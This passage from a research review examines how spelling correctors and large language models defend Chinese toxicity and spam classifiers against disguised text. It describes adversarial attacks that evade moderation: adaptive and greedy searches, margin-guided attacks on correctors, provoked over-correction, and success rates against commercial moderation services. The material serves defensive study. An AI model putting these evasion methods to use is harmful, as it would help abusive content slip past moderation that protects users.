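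Even on spam, changing the classifier worked better than Pycorrector. The team's own defence, AdvGraph, builds a graph linking characters that look or sound alike and gives the classifier a vector for each character's position in it. TextCNN with AdvGraph identified 91.6% of the disguised spam, and its clean accuracy stayed at 92.8%. The comparison did not include a corrector trained on disguised text, such as TextShield's translation model.

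### LIMIT in front of BERT

Feng and colleagues tested LIMIT as a correction step before a BERT classifier on five Chinese tasks. They trained BERT on unaltered text and altered only the test sets, using the same kinds of change that LIMIT had learned to undo. The number of changes averaged about 15% of a text's characters. The procedure they describe doesn't use a classifier to choose the changes, so they are closer to random damage than to an attack aimed at the word that most affects the classification.

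The table gives accuracy in per cent and gains in percentage points.

| Task | What BERT decides | Clean | Altered | Altered, then corrected by LIMIT | Gain over BERT | Gain stated by Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | The topic of a news item | 66.6 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AFQMC | Whether two questions mean the same | 75.1 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| CMNLI | How one sentence follows from another | 80.8 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
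| IFLYTEK | The category of a long text | 58.4 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| COLD | Whether a post is offensive | 93.1 | 80.5 | 82.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

COLD, which Ma and colleagues call COLDataset, is the dataset closest to moderation. The alterations lowered BERT's score on it by 12.6 points, and LIMIT recovered 1.9 points, about 15% of the loss.

The gains Feng and colleagues report match the accuracy figures on only two tasks. All five gains do match LIMIT's lead over CreAT, an adversarial training method they used as another baseline. On AFQMC, for example, CreAT scored 70.5%, so LIMIT was 1.9 points ahead of it but no better than plain BERT.

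The clean scores are also suspicious. Feng and colleagues report the same clean accuracy with and without LIMIT on all five tasks, which they explain by saying that LIMIT only removes alterations from the input. But in their own tests, LIMIT over-corrected between 24 and 43 of the 1,000 sentences in each of four correction test sets. A corrector that changes correct text this often would probably change at least one of the five scores.

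Feng and colleagues' tests on writing advertisements, titles and summaries suggest the same. On clean text, LIMIT and two other correctors, RobustGEC and ATINTER, have identical scores on all three tasks. Only PROTECT differs, scoring one to two points lower on the main measure. The simplest explanation is that Feng and colleagues did not run LIMIT on the clean texts and copied the undefended model's score.

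Two other results are hard to explain. On IFLYTEK, BERT did better on altered and corrected text than on the clean originals. On COLD, plain BERT and four versions with adversarial training all scored 93.1% on clean text and 80.5% on altered text, though separately trained classifiers rarely agree so closely.

LIMIT's break-even share cannot be calculated without a reliable score on clean posts. If LIMIT lowered the score on clean posts by one point, as TextShield's translation model did, about 34% of posts would have to be disguised for its 1.9-point gain on COLD to offset the loss. If it lowered the score by 0.2 points, the share would be about 10%.

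LIMIT's gain on COLD is far smaller than the 37 points in the TextShield study, but the tests are very different. TextShield's translation model learned from posts like those it was tested on, whereas LIMIT learned from Wikipedia, which contains few insults. TextShield's disguised posts were all toxic, and more than half of them got past the undefended classifier. On COLD, BERT still classified 80.5% of the altered posts correctly, so correction had fewer errors to fix.

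LIMIT's results also show that restoration scores can predict classification accuracy poorly. Its decoding rule improved correction F1 on the Hybrid test set far more than training it on its own mistakes did. But the decoding rule raised BERT's accuracy by only 0.3 points on CMNLI and 0.4 on IFLYTEK, while the training raised it by 1.3 and 3.1.

### Correcting only suspicious text

One way to reduce the harm is to leave most posts alone. If a detector passes a share d of the disguised posts to the corrector and wrongly passes a share a of the clean ones, the break-even share becomes

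p > (a × c) / (d × g + a × c)

If a detector sent 80% of the disguised posts and 10% of the clean ones to TextShield's translation model, the break-even share of disguised posts for abuse would fall from 2.6% to about 0.3%. The detector's rates are illustrative, and the result is probably too optimistic, because the clean posts a detector flags are likely to contain unusual words, which a corrector is most likely to spoil.

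*Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes an early English filter that searches text for disguised forms of words on a list of toxic terms and rewrites only those. C2TU applies a similar idea to Chinese. Its low rate of false changes should protect a classifier from most over-correction, but in their main experiments Ma and colleagues score the restored text, not a classifier's decisions.

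Tests on English classifiers show both the benefit and the risk of selective correction. *TextShelter* (2025) describes a multi-step defence that starts by converting lookalike symbols to ordinary letters. This step leaves text without such symbols unchanged, and accuracy on clean film reviews remained stable. The next step, a spelling corrector that can change any word, lowered that accuracy slightly. The same experiments included DISP, an older method that predicts which words an attacker has altered and repairs only those. It flagged some correct words, and when combined with a separate spelling corrector, it spoiled some of that corrector's work.

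### Classifying both versions

A site could also classify each post twice, once as written and once after correction, and flag it if either version looks toxic. If a corrector replaces an openly written insult, the original still goes through the classifier. In the example of 100,000 posts, this rule would catch the 40 openly toxic posts that the classifier missed after the translation model changed them, as well as every disguised post that correction alone would have caught.

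The rule does nothing for harmless posts, because it would flag any that the classifier judges toxic either before or after correction. It therefore suits general-purpose correctors, which are known to erase toxic words, better than C2TU, whose false matches add them. On abuse, though, the rule may gain little with Pycorrector, which helped TextCNN catch only 0.3 points more of the disguised posts.

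The TextShield study, the 2021 study and Feng and colleagues report no test of this rule. Such a test would need disguised toxic posts and a large sample of ordinary traffic, including harmless posts with puns and unusual spellings. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer source of disguised posts, a collection of 500 offensive posts from the social platform RedNote whose writers disguised them with similar-sounding text. These would be a hard test for TextShield's translation model, which repaired few substitutions of that kind. Because all 500 are offensive, they could not be used to measure how many harmless posts a corrector would cause a classifier to flag.

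## How can an attacker target the corrector itself?

An attacker facing a corrector C and a classifier F needs a disguised text x′ that is still misclassified after correction, so that F(C(x′)) is not the true label y. This can happen if the corrector leaves the disguise in place, replaces it with another wrong word, or wrongly changes a word the attacker never touched. The last two errors can't occur when the classifier works alone.

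Researchers test such a defence in two ways. In a transfer attack, they disguise texts to fool the classifier alone, then run them through the corrector. In an adaptive attack, they disguise texts to fool the corrector and classifier together, so the search keeps only changes that still fool the classifier after correction.

A transfer attack understates the risk because it picks a disguise without checking whether the corrector can repair it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 disguises of an insult get past the classifier on its own and the corrector repairs 18 of them. A disguise picked at random from the 20 has a one in ten chance of evading the full system, but an attacker who can test all 20 against that system will always find one that works.

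The adaptive attack needs no special access either. Anyone who submits posts to a site that corrects its input is already testing the corrector and classifier together, as Li and colleagues point out in the TextShield study. The transfer attack is more unusual in practice because it requires a copy of the classifier without its corrector.

### Two attacks on TextShield

For the transfer test, Li and colleagues generated 1,000 disguised texts that fooled each undefended classifier, then ran them on that classifier's defended versions. For the adaptive test, they attacked each defended system directly, starting from 2,000 texts it had classified correctly. The table gives the attack success rate against TextCNN in per cent. For sound and shape information, it shows the version that did better in the adaptive test.

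| Defence | Abuse, transfer | Abuse, adaptive | Pornography, transfer | Pornography, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (by design) | 86.0 | 100 (by design) | 83.9 |
| Pycorrector | 74.9 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 82.3 |
| Baidu's TextCorrector | 92.9 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 77.3 |
| TextShield's translation model | 21.9 | 37.5 | 17.0 | 42.8 |
| Sound and shape information, no corrector | 37.1 | 62.2 | 32.3 | 59.5 |
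| Translation model with sound and shape information | 8.8 | 21.9 | 9.0 | 23.6 |

The general-purpose correctors hardly hindered the adaptive attack. The translation model cut the attack's success by more than half on abuse and by about half on pornography, but the attack still succeeded far more often than one would expect from the transfer test.

The real gap between the two tests is wider than the table shows, because the percentages have different bases. The transfer figure is a share of texts that had already fooled the plain classifier, while the adaptive figure is a share of all the correctly classified texts in the sample. To compare them, multiply the transfer figure by the success rate against the plain classifier:

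- **Abuse:** 0.860 × 0.219 ≈ 18.8%, against 37.5% for the adaptive attack
- **Pornography:** 0.839 × 0.170 ≈ 14.3%, against 42.8%

So adapting to the translation model roughly doubled the attack's success on abuse and tripled it on pornography. The same conversion explains why the transfer attack seems to beat the adaptive one against Baidu's corrector on abuse. The transfer attack's 92.9% becomes 79.9%, almost the same as the adaptive attack's 78.6%. These conversions are approximate, because Li and colleagues drew the adaptive texts from only the test and validation data, while the transfer texts came from the whole datasets and may include some that the classifier trained on.

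BiLSTM was easier to attack. With the translation model in front of it, the adaptive attack succeeded on 45.0% of the abuse texts and 54.8% of the pornography texts. Using sound and shape information without any corrector gave the same rate on pornography.

A second study, by Li and colleagues, found the same weakness in Pycorrector. Pycorrector had noticeably helped both classifiers on disguised spam and film reviews written by people. When the researchers attacked Pycorrector and the classifier together, using 1,000 texts for each task, Pycorrector lowered the attack success rate by only 0.6 to 4.3 percentage points, from starting rates of 70% to 77%. After examining the corrected texts, they concluded that the corrector was vulnerable and that the defence depended on the quality of its corrections. Their own method, AdvGraph, changes the classifier's input vectors rather than the text,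 and it lowered the rate to between 39% and 43%.

### Why the adaptive figures may still be too low

The defence made successful attacks rarer, but those that succeeded took no more effort. A successful adaptive attack on the undefended TextCNN abuse detector changed 2.19 words and took 66 queries on average. With the translation model and the sound and shape information, the averages were 1.93 words and 63 queries. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks that still succeeded were mostly on longer texts, which their models handle worse. These texts were longer in the comparison of text lengths.

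The search was also greedy. At each step it keeps only the change that lowers the classifier's confidence most, so it can miss a combination that would have worked. Against the plain BiLSTM abuse classifier, more than 40% of the replacements lowered confidence in the toxic label by over 0.4. Against the classifier with the full TextShield defence, nearly all of them lowered it by less than 0.2. Smaller falls can mean that the classifier is more robust, but they also give a greedy search less information to guide it, so a more thorough search might find changes that this one missed.

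The attack could also use only the six kinds of disguise that the translation model had learned to undo, so the results don't show how well the model would handle a new kind.

Li and colleagues left white-box attacks to future work. In these attacks, the attacker can see the models' internals and could calculate which changes would do the most harm. They consider this access unlikely in practice, which is fair for a system that a company keeps on its own servers but less reassuring for a site that uses a free corrector, which an attacker can also download and study.

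Commercial services did no better. Li and colleagues ran the attack on text-moderation services from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease, whose providers said their services could handle substitutions by sound and shape. The attack succeeded on 81% to 94% of the texts. The results are from 2020, and the services have probably changed since.

### Changes that a corrector has not learned

Most SIGHAN-style correctors cannot undo edits that change a text's length. Feng and colleagues tested Soft-Masked BERT, which looks for errors before correcting them, on disguised text. Its F1 was 50.6% on split characters, 34.5% on full pinyin and 25.8% on a mixture of disguises. It fell to 16.7% when the mixture also contained insertions, deletions, reversed characters and Unicode changes.

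A corrector can still do badly even if it can change a text's length. RobustGEC generates a new sentence, so its output can be shorter or longer than the input. It was trained to give stable corrections when the surrounding text changes, but it scored 15.4% on the same mixture. LIMIT, which was trained on the kinds of change in that mixture, scored 66.8%.

A corrector trained on one kind of disguise can still have trouble with its variants. In the adaptive attack on TextShield, replacing characters with pinyin was the most effective change, especially when the attack then slightly altered the pinyin. Li and colleagues give two reasons. A pinyin spelling is several times as long as the characters it replaces, which disrupts a classifier that reads character by character, and each spelling can be altered in too many ways for the training pairs to cover. They propose restoring the standard pinyin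 and then converting it to characters.

Inserting stray characters inside a word was one of the two disguises that real users favoured most, but it was among the least useful to the attack, even against the undefended classifier. Users who can't see a classifier's confidence may choose a disguise because it is easy to type, so a corrector tuned to their habits could be poorly prepared for an attacker who measures which disguises work.

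The best evidence on characters outside the corrector's confusion set is still Wu and colleagues' finding that a BERT corrector does very badly on pairs of wrong and right characters that were not in its training data.

### Cloaks that are ordinary words

A corrector has little reason to change a disguise that makes sense in its sentence. In Simple-CSC's similarity table, keeping a character scores about 42 times as high as replacing it with one that has the same pinyin. The corrector therefore makes the replacement only if the language model assigns it more than about 42 times the probability of the input character. If both characters of a word are disguised this way, the factor is squared, to about 1,750.

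In a sentence about betting, the language model can easily score 赌博 ("gambling") above a nonsense pair like 堵搏 by more than that threshold. The margin may be too small to correct 辣鸡, the popular disguise for 垃圾 ("rubbish"). Simple-CSC's faithfulness reward can raise the threshold further.

The TextShield study does not score such cloaks separately, but *NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) offers a rough English parallel. It collected 322 sentences that each contained a misspelling with two plausible corrections, such as "begger" for "beggar" or "bigger". Its BERT corrector, the best of ten on this set, corrected 72.1% of these misspellings and 79.1% of ordinary ones in learners' writing. JamSpell, a free spelling checker that considers only short sequences of words, corrected 52.3% and 68.9%. The Chinese case is probably harder. "Begger" is not an English word, so the corrector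 can at least detect an error, whereas 辣鸡 is a real word with every character correctly written.

### Substitutions by sound

TextShield's translation model repaired most inserted characters but few similar-sounding substitutions. An attacker who knew this would choose such substitutions over insertions, and an adaptive search can find the weakness by trial and error.

The sound information in TextShield's classifier partly covers this gap. The system converts each character to pinyin and learns a vector for the pinyin spelling. 色情 ("pornography") and its disguise 涩情 are both *sèqíng*, so they get the same sound vectors even if the corrector misses the disguise. A small network also turns a 24×24-pixel image of each character into a vector that represents its shape. The translation model and the sound and shape information fail on different disguises, which helps explain why the adaptive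 attack on abuse detection had a success rate of 21.9% against both together, compared with 37.5% against the translation model alone and 62.2% against the sound and shape information alone.

### Provoked over-correction

An attacker may also benefit when a corrector changes correct characters. General-purpose correctors already remove some openly written insults. Altering the words around an insult can lower the probability that the language model assigns to it, which may make a corrector more likely to remove it.

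In the transfer test, Li and colleagues also ran the original, undisguised texts through each defended system, which shows how often correction alone can change a decision. TextCNN had classified all of the abuse texts correctly on its own, but it got 9.4% of them wrong with Pycorrector in front, 2.2% with Baidu's corrector and 0.6% with the translation model. The 9.4% is higher than Pycorrector's four-point loss in the ordinary clean test, perhaps because an attack had succeeded on all of these texts, and the classifier's decision on such texts may be easier to change.

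Indirect evidence suggests that the attacks benefited from Pycorrector's mistakes. In all four TextShield comparisons, successful attacks changed fewer words with Pycorrector in place than without it, for example 1.91 instead of 2.19 for TextCNN on abuse. The 2021 study found a smaller difference in the same direction in all four of its comparisons. If Pycorrector only repaired damage, attackers should have needed more changes. But neither study reports how many of the successful texts contained a correct character that Pycorrector had changed, so this explanation remains an inference.

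An attacker can also insert as many errors as readers will tolerate. This exploits the weakness of BERT-based correctors on texts with several typos, which *CRASpell* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2022) also reports.

### Attacks on a corrector alone

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and Exploitation*, attacked spelling correctors directly, with no classifier involved. They are a different team from the one behind TextShield, and their aim was to find a corrector's weak spots and train on them. The attack starts from a sentence that the corrector handles perfectly. For each position i it calculates

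margin(i) = score of the right character − highest score of any other character

The scores are the corrector's own ratings of each candidate before it makes its choice. A small margin means that the corrector nearly chose something else. The attack then:

1. takes the position with the smallest margin;
2. replaces the character there with the member of its confusion set that the corrector rates highest;
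3. runs the corrector again, and repeats the process if the output is still right and the limit on changes allows it.

In step 2, the attack picks the similar character that the corrector rates most plausible at that position, which favours substitutes that fit the context.

The main tests limited changes to 2% of a sentence's characters. At that limit, the published procedure as written allows one change in a 31-character sentence, the average length in the 2015 SIGHAN set, and two in a 74-character sentence, the average in the 2013 set. The table shows sentence-level correction F1 on the 2015 set, in per cent.

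| Corrector | Clean | Under attack | Clean, after extra training | Under attack, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.4 | 13.7 | 78.2 | 36.0 |
| SpellGCN | 71.5 | 17.4 | 77.8 | 25.2 |
| Soft-Masked BERT | 69.6 | 5.3 | 73.8 | 11.4 |

A single well-chosen character in an average sentence was enough to remove most of a corrector's score. Across all three test sets, the attack lowered detection and correction F1 by an average of 51.6 points.

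Soft-Masked BERT often detected the error but replaced it with the wrong character. On the 2013 set, its detection F1 under attack was 27.7% and its correction F1 was 4.0%. For a filter, a wrong replacement can be as bad as leaving the attacker's character in place, because the classifier still does not receive the original.

The extra training had two stages. The correctors first trained on 9 million sentences from Wikipedia and the social network Weibo. A program had replaced a quarter of the characters in these sentences, usually with a member of the confusion set and one time in ten with a random character. Li and colleagues then attacked the correctors on their training sentences and added the successful attacks to the training data.

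On the 2015 set, the two stages together recovered about 37% of the F1 that BERT lost to the attack, 14% of SpellGCN's loss and 9% of Soft-Masked BERT's. The second stage raised BERT's score under attack from 26.9% to 36.0% but left SpellGCN's at 25.2%. It lowered scores on clean text by less than 1.1 points on average, which was less than the first stage had raised them.

Li and colleagues conclude that plain BERT resists the attack best, and suggest that the modules added in the other two models make them more likely to overfit. The figures only partly support this. Before the extra training, SpellGCN had a higher correction F1 under attack than BERT on all three test sets. BERT took the lead because it gained much more from the training.

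This attack needs more access than a website's user has, because it uses the corrector's scores for every character and the right answer. The results therefore measure how fragile the correctors are, not how often a user could exploit them. An attacker with a copy of a public corrector could prepare texts on that copy, but Li and colleagues did not test whether disguises made for one corrector also defeat another.

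Repeated training of this kind resembles LIMIT's practice of learning from its own wrong outputs, but this method searches for the inputs that cause them. Feng and colleagues tested LIMIT on random alterations, so their results don't show how well it resists a search for weak spots.

### Why fewer errors can mean a weaker defence

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that the corrector that makes the fewest mistakes can be the wrong choice for defending a classifier. They put an English corrector in front of classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Their attacker could swap, drop, add or replace letters inside a word, and tried every permitted edit until the classifier's decision changed.

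The corrector had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and was tested with three ways of handling a word outside it. It could leave the word unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second corrector, which was trained on a larger collection of reviews and had a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

They also measured how many different results an attacker could force out of each version, which they call sensitivity. To measure it, they took a sentence, misspelled one word in every way the attack allows, and counted the different outputs:

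sensitivity = average over sentences of (number of different outputs ÷ number of misspelled versions)

Two outputs count as different only if the classifier would receive different input. If a word has 50 possible misspellings and the corrector turns 45 of them into the right word and the other 5 into 5 different wrong words, there are 6 outputs and the sensitivity is 12%. If it turns all 5 into "a", there are 2 outputs and the sensitivity is 4%. (These figures are illustrative.)

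The table compares the three versions' accuracy, in per cent, under attacks that change one or two characters. The word-based classifier is a BiLSTM that looks up whole words, while BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces.

| Treatment of unknown words | Word error rate | Sensitivity, word-based classifier | Accuracy, word-based classifier | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
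| Pass through | 10.2 | 11.3 | 63.2 / 52.4 | 30.3 | 68.0 / 58.5 |
| Second corrector | 6.9 | 13.1 | 59.6 / 49.0 | 14.7 | 73.0 / 67.5 |
| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 63.2 / 54.0 | 11.3 | 75.0 / 68.0 |

With the word-based classifier, the version with a second corrector had by far the lowest word error rate but gave the weakest protection. This classifier treats all unknown words alike, so it doesn't distinguish between misspellings that are left uncorrected. The second corrector replaces them with guesses, and different misspellings lead to different guesses, which gives the attacker more options.

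BERT treats each unfamiliar spelling differently, so passing words through unchanged was the worst of the three options for BERT. Replacing them with a neutral word worked best, even though it had the highest word error rate.

A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an insult has 200 possible disguises, and the classifier has a 5% chance of being fooled by each different wrong output, independently of the others. One corrector restores 180 disguises and turns the other 20 into 20 different wrong words. An attacker who can try them all succeeds with probability

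1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Another corrector restores only 160 and turns the other 40 into the same neutral word. It makes twice as many errors, but the attacker gets only one chance. Losing the insult altogether may fool the classifier more often than an ordinary wrong word would, yet even if it did so 30% of the time, the second corrector would be the better defence. (The figures are illustrative, and real outputs would not be independent.)

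The neutral word lowers accuracy on clean text. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 89% to 84%, because the corrector replaced correctly spelled names.

Better correction often helps. Jayanthi and colleagues later compared a stronger corrector, which makes more use of context, with the pass-through version on the same film-review test. The stronger corrector protected the classifier better in 22 of 30 comparisons and worse in the other 8.

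Pruthi and colleagues worked only on English, but their argument should carry over to Chinese, where a classifier looks up a separate vector for each character. If a corrector leaves unfamiliar substitutes as they are, every homophone of a disguised character gives the attacker another input to try. When C2TU succeeds, it narrows this choice by turning all the sound-alikes of a listed word back into that word. TextShield's sound vectors have a similar effect inside the classifier, since characters with the same pinyin share one vector.

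## Do large language models make a separate corrector unnecessary?

Some large language models would gain little from a separate corrector, but others are still much less accurate on disguised text. In tests published in September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) labelled posts with split characters almost as accurately as the originals, while GPT-5.4 mini (2026) lost 31 points of accuracy on a harder disguise. In one small experiment, telling a model to restore the text before judging it also worked well. But none of these tests put a separate corrector in front of a large model, so the evidence for doing so is indirect.

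### Nine models and eight disguises

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, took 2,533 toxic sentences from ToxiCN. GPT-4o-mini (2024) picked out the toxic words, and a program disguised them in eight ways. Five also appear in the TextShield study: similar shapes, split characters, traditional forms, full pinyin and homophones. The other three are pinyin initials (*bz* for 婊子, *biǎozi*, "whore"), shuffled characters, and emoji, such as a skull for 杀 ("kill"). The changes affected about 28% of the characters. Native speakers rated the results for readability, and the team discarded those scoring below 3 out of 5, which left 20,087 texts.

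The team then asked nine models whether each text was toxic. They were o3-mini (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (both 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (2025), and GLM-4-Air, Qwen-turbo, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B (all 2024). The table gives the percentage of toxic texts they detected when given instructions in Chinese.

| Disguise | Average of nine models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo |
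|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 90.6 |
| Homophones | 51.3 | 49.0 | 39.0 | 68.1 |
| Pinyin initials | 56.5 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 79.1 |
| Similar shape | 69.3 | 66.5 | 59.6 | 85.9 |
| Split characters | 69.4 | 74.2 | 56.0 | 83.0 |
| Emoji | 73.6 | 73.3 | 59.4 | 90.2 |
| Shuffled characters | 77.5 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 89.9 |
| Full pinyin | 79.4 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 94.0 |
| Traditional forms | 89.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 | 94.9 |

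A perfect corrector would restore every disguised text to the original, so the first row shows roughly what it could achieve. On homophones it could add about 35 points on average. On traditional forms it would make GPT-4o worse, because GPT-4o detected 93.7% of those texts but only 81.3% of the undisguised ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that traditional forms and full pinyin make models more sensitive to harmful content. They disguised only toxic texts, so their results don't show whether unusual spelling also makes a model more likely to flag harmless ones.

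The wording of the request mattered as well. With English instructions, GPT-4o's average over the eight disguises fell from 72.6% to 44.3%.

### Higher detection without better reading

A site could also try to teach the model about disguises. Yang and colleagues tried this on three of the eight kinds, first by putting ten labelled examples of each kind in the prompt and then by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 10, 20 or 40 examples. They also tested a prompt that tells the model to restore the text first. The table shows the percentage of disguised posts GPT-4o-mini detected and the percentage of harmless posts it wrongly flagged.

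| Method | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 59.0 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 2.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | 87.1 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | 98.1 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 30.6 |
| Restore first, then judge | 97.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 3.2 |

After fine-tuning, the model detected almost all toxic posts but also flagged nearly a third of harmless ones. More examples did not help, as it flagged 33% of harmless posts with 20 examples and 31% with 40. One of these posts admired someone who runs five kilometres a day and joked that the writer's own legs would break. Yang and colleagues do not say how many fine-tuning examples were harmless. If nearly all were toxic, the model may have learned little more than to answer "toxic" more often.

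Native speakers also checked whether the models had understood the disguised words. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini misread 73% of the split characters, 60% of the pinyin initials and 30% of the emoji in the texts they checked. In one post, the writer used split characters to say that somebody looks like a 猴 ("monkey") and that it is no wonder people discriminate against him. The model took "monkey" for "dog" and part of "discriminate" for "whore", but still correctly classified the post as toxic.

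The misreading percentages are consistent with samples of about 30 texts or fewer, so they are rough. The study's F1 scores are also hard to reconcile with its other figures. GPT-4o-mini detected 67% of the disguised texts on average and flagged under 3% of the harmless ones, which should give an F1 of about 0.8, but the published figure is 0.60.

### Restoring the text inside the prompt

The "restore first" row comes from the closest thing to a test of correction in front of a large language model. The prompt has three steps:

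1. Decide whether the sentence may contain hidden toxic meaning.
2. Look for split characters, pinyin initials and emoji, and restore the original words.
3. Judge whether the post is toxic, using both the original and the restored sentence.

This caught 38 percentage points more of the split-character texts than the plain instruction and flagged only 0.4 points more of the harmless posts. If harmless posts are representative of all undisguised ones, the break-even formula c / (g + c) implies that it would improve overall accuracy on a site where just over 1% of posts had split characters. For fine-tuning on ten examples, that share would have to be about 42%. Misreadings also fell, to 48% for split characters, 39% for pinyin initials and 13% for emoji.

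It is unclear how much of the gain came from restoring the text, because the prompt also names the three kinds of disguise in the test and includes worked examples. Yang and colleagues did not test a prompt with the same information but no restoring step. They also did not try the prompt on homophones, the kind of disguise the nine models missed most often. They scored only the verdicts and a small sample of readings, so it is unknown how many words the model restored correctly.

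Step-by-step reasoning alone can make a model worse at catching offensive comments. Guo and colleagues collected 500 RedNote comments, of which 250 are offensive and 250 are harmless but contain puns or typing errors. When told to reason before answering, GPT-4o (November 2024 version) caught 37% of the offensive comments, compared with 44% without reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B (2024) fell from 59% to 47%. In one comment, 大厦避风了 (*dàshà bìfēng le*, "the building is sheltered from the wind") sounds like "this idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o missed the insult, reasoning that the sentence was an ordinary description with no homophones.

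Guo and colleagues also gave the models the comment's pinyin, without tones, next to the original text. With the pinyin, GPT-4o caught 125 offensive comments instead of 109 and wrongly flagged 9 harmless ones instead of 6. Qwen2.5-32B (2024) caught 145 instead of 131, with 39 false alarms instead of 37. Adding pinyin takes little work and keeps the original text, so the writer's choice of an odd spelling is still visible to the model. Still, even o3-mini, which had the best F1 in the study at 67.2%, caught only 136 of the 250 offensive comments.

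### Models from 2026

The most recent test, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), uses 980 texts from three Chinese collections, including those of Yang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues, and changes how the characters look. One method splits a character into its parts, so that 加 (*jiā*, "add") becomes 力口. The other uses lookalike symbols from other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ for 加.

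People can read these forms. Two annotators saw 572 altered characters with no surrounding text and identified the original 99.1% of the time. They got every lookalike from another script right, but the published percentages imply that there were only about 30 of these. The researchers had removed forms they considered unrecoverable, so the 99.1% figure doesn't cover everything a user might invent.

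The twelve models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B, both from late 2025, and ten models from 2026. Each model labelled texts as hostile to a group, abusive in some other way, benign, or too unclear to judge. The table gives percentage accuracy on a balanced subset of 157 texts, with a general instruction and with characters altered throughout the text.

| Model | Original text | Split characters | Lookalikes from other scripts |
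|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.5 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4 | 63.1 | 56.7 |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 56.7 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7 | 63.7 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.5 | 63.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 49.7 |
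| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2 | 42.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0 | 51.6 | 33.8 |

The gap between the first column and the others is roughly the most accuracy that a perfect corrector could recover. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the gap is at most two points, or about three texts. For GPT-5.5, the most accurate model on the original texts, it is 21 points on lookalikes. A strong model is therefore not always robust to disguised text, so a site would have to test its own model to know whether a corrector was worth adding.

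Over all 980 texts and all conditions, the alterations raised the share of harmful posts that models missed by 6.1 points and the share of other posts that models wrongly flagged by 4.7 points. Altering only the words that decide the label lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, altering only the other words by 2.1, and altering both by 8.5. The other words therefore matter too, perhaps because a model needs them to work out the disguised ones.

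Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped only a little. On the balanced subset, it raised the share of originally correct decisions that stayed correct despite the lookalikes from 76.2% to 77.6%. GPT-5.5 gained more than most, with its share rising from 66.7% to 76.8% when characters were altered throughout.

### Recognising, restoring and judging

To moderate a disguised post, a system has to detect that a word is disguised, work out which word it stands for and decide whether the whole sentence breaks a rule. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. GPT-4o-mini detected that something was wrong with the post about the monkey and judged it correctly, but restored the wrong words. A model may also restore a slur correctly but fail to recognise that the writer is quoting it to criticise it.

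Wang and colleagues tried to separate the stages by prompting each model to copy the text as it appears, write out the intended message, summarise its meaning and then choose a label. A program then identifies the first stage that went wrong. Of the answers on altered texts, 25% first failed at copying, 12% at restoring and 33% at judging, while 30% passed every stage. These shares depend heavily on how closely the program requires the wording to match. The share for copying ranged from 17% to 34% under stricter and looser settings.

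The judging category also includes some failures to restore the text. The program accepts a restored text if it is at least 70% similar to the original, so a long sentence can pass while the crucial word is still disguised. In one hostile post about feminists, GPT-5.5 left the second character of 女权 ("feminism") split into 木 and 又, and the program recorded an error of judgement that a corrector might have prevented.

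A corrector could not prevent most of the other errors. Before any alteration, the models chose the reference label for only about half of the 980 texts, as calculated from the published figures. Some of these disagreements arise because the labels themselves are disputable. Two annotators labelled every text independently, and their agreement, adjusted for chance, was only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correcting the spelling does not help when a post is hard to judge even in plain Chinese.

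### Characters hidden inside tokens

Part of the difficulty may be that a language model receives text as numbered tokens, each of which may be a single character or a whole word. A common word such as 大量的 ("a large amount of") can be one token, while a version with one wrong character breaks into three. The model then has to learn that those three tokens correspond to the original one, and the numbers don't indicate which character replaced which.

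Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *C-LLM*, found that large models are poor at ordinary spelling correction. Given ten examples and tested on typos made mainly with pinyin typing tools, GPT-4 (2023) scored a sentence-level correction F1 of 54.1%, against 69.9% for SCOPE. One in ten of its outputs had the wrong number of characters. About 35% of the characters it predicted did not sound like the ones they replaced, and these accounted for about 70% of its errors.

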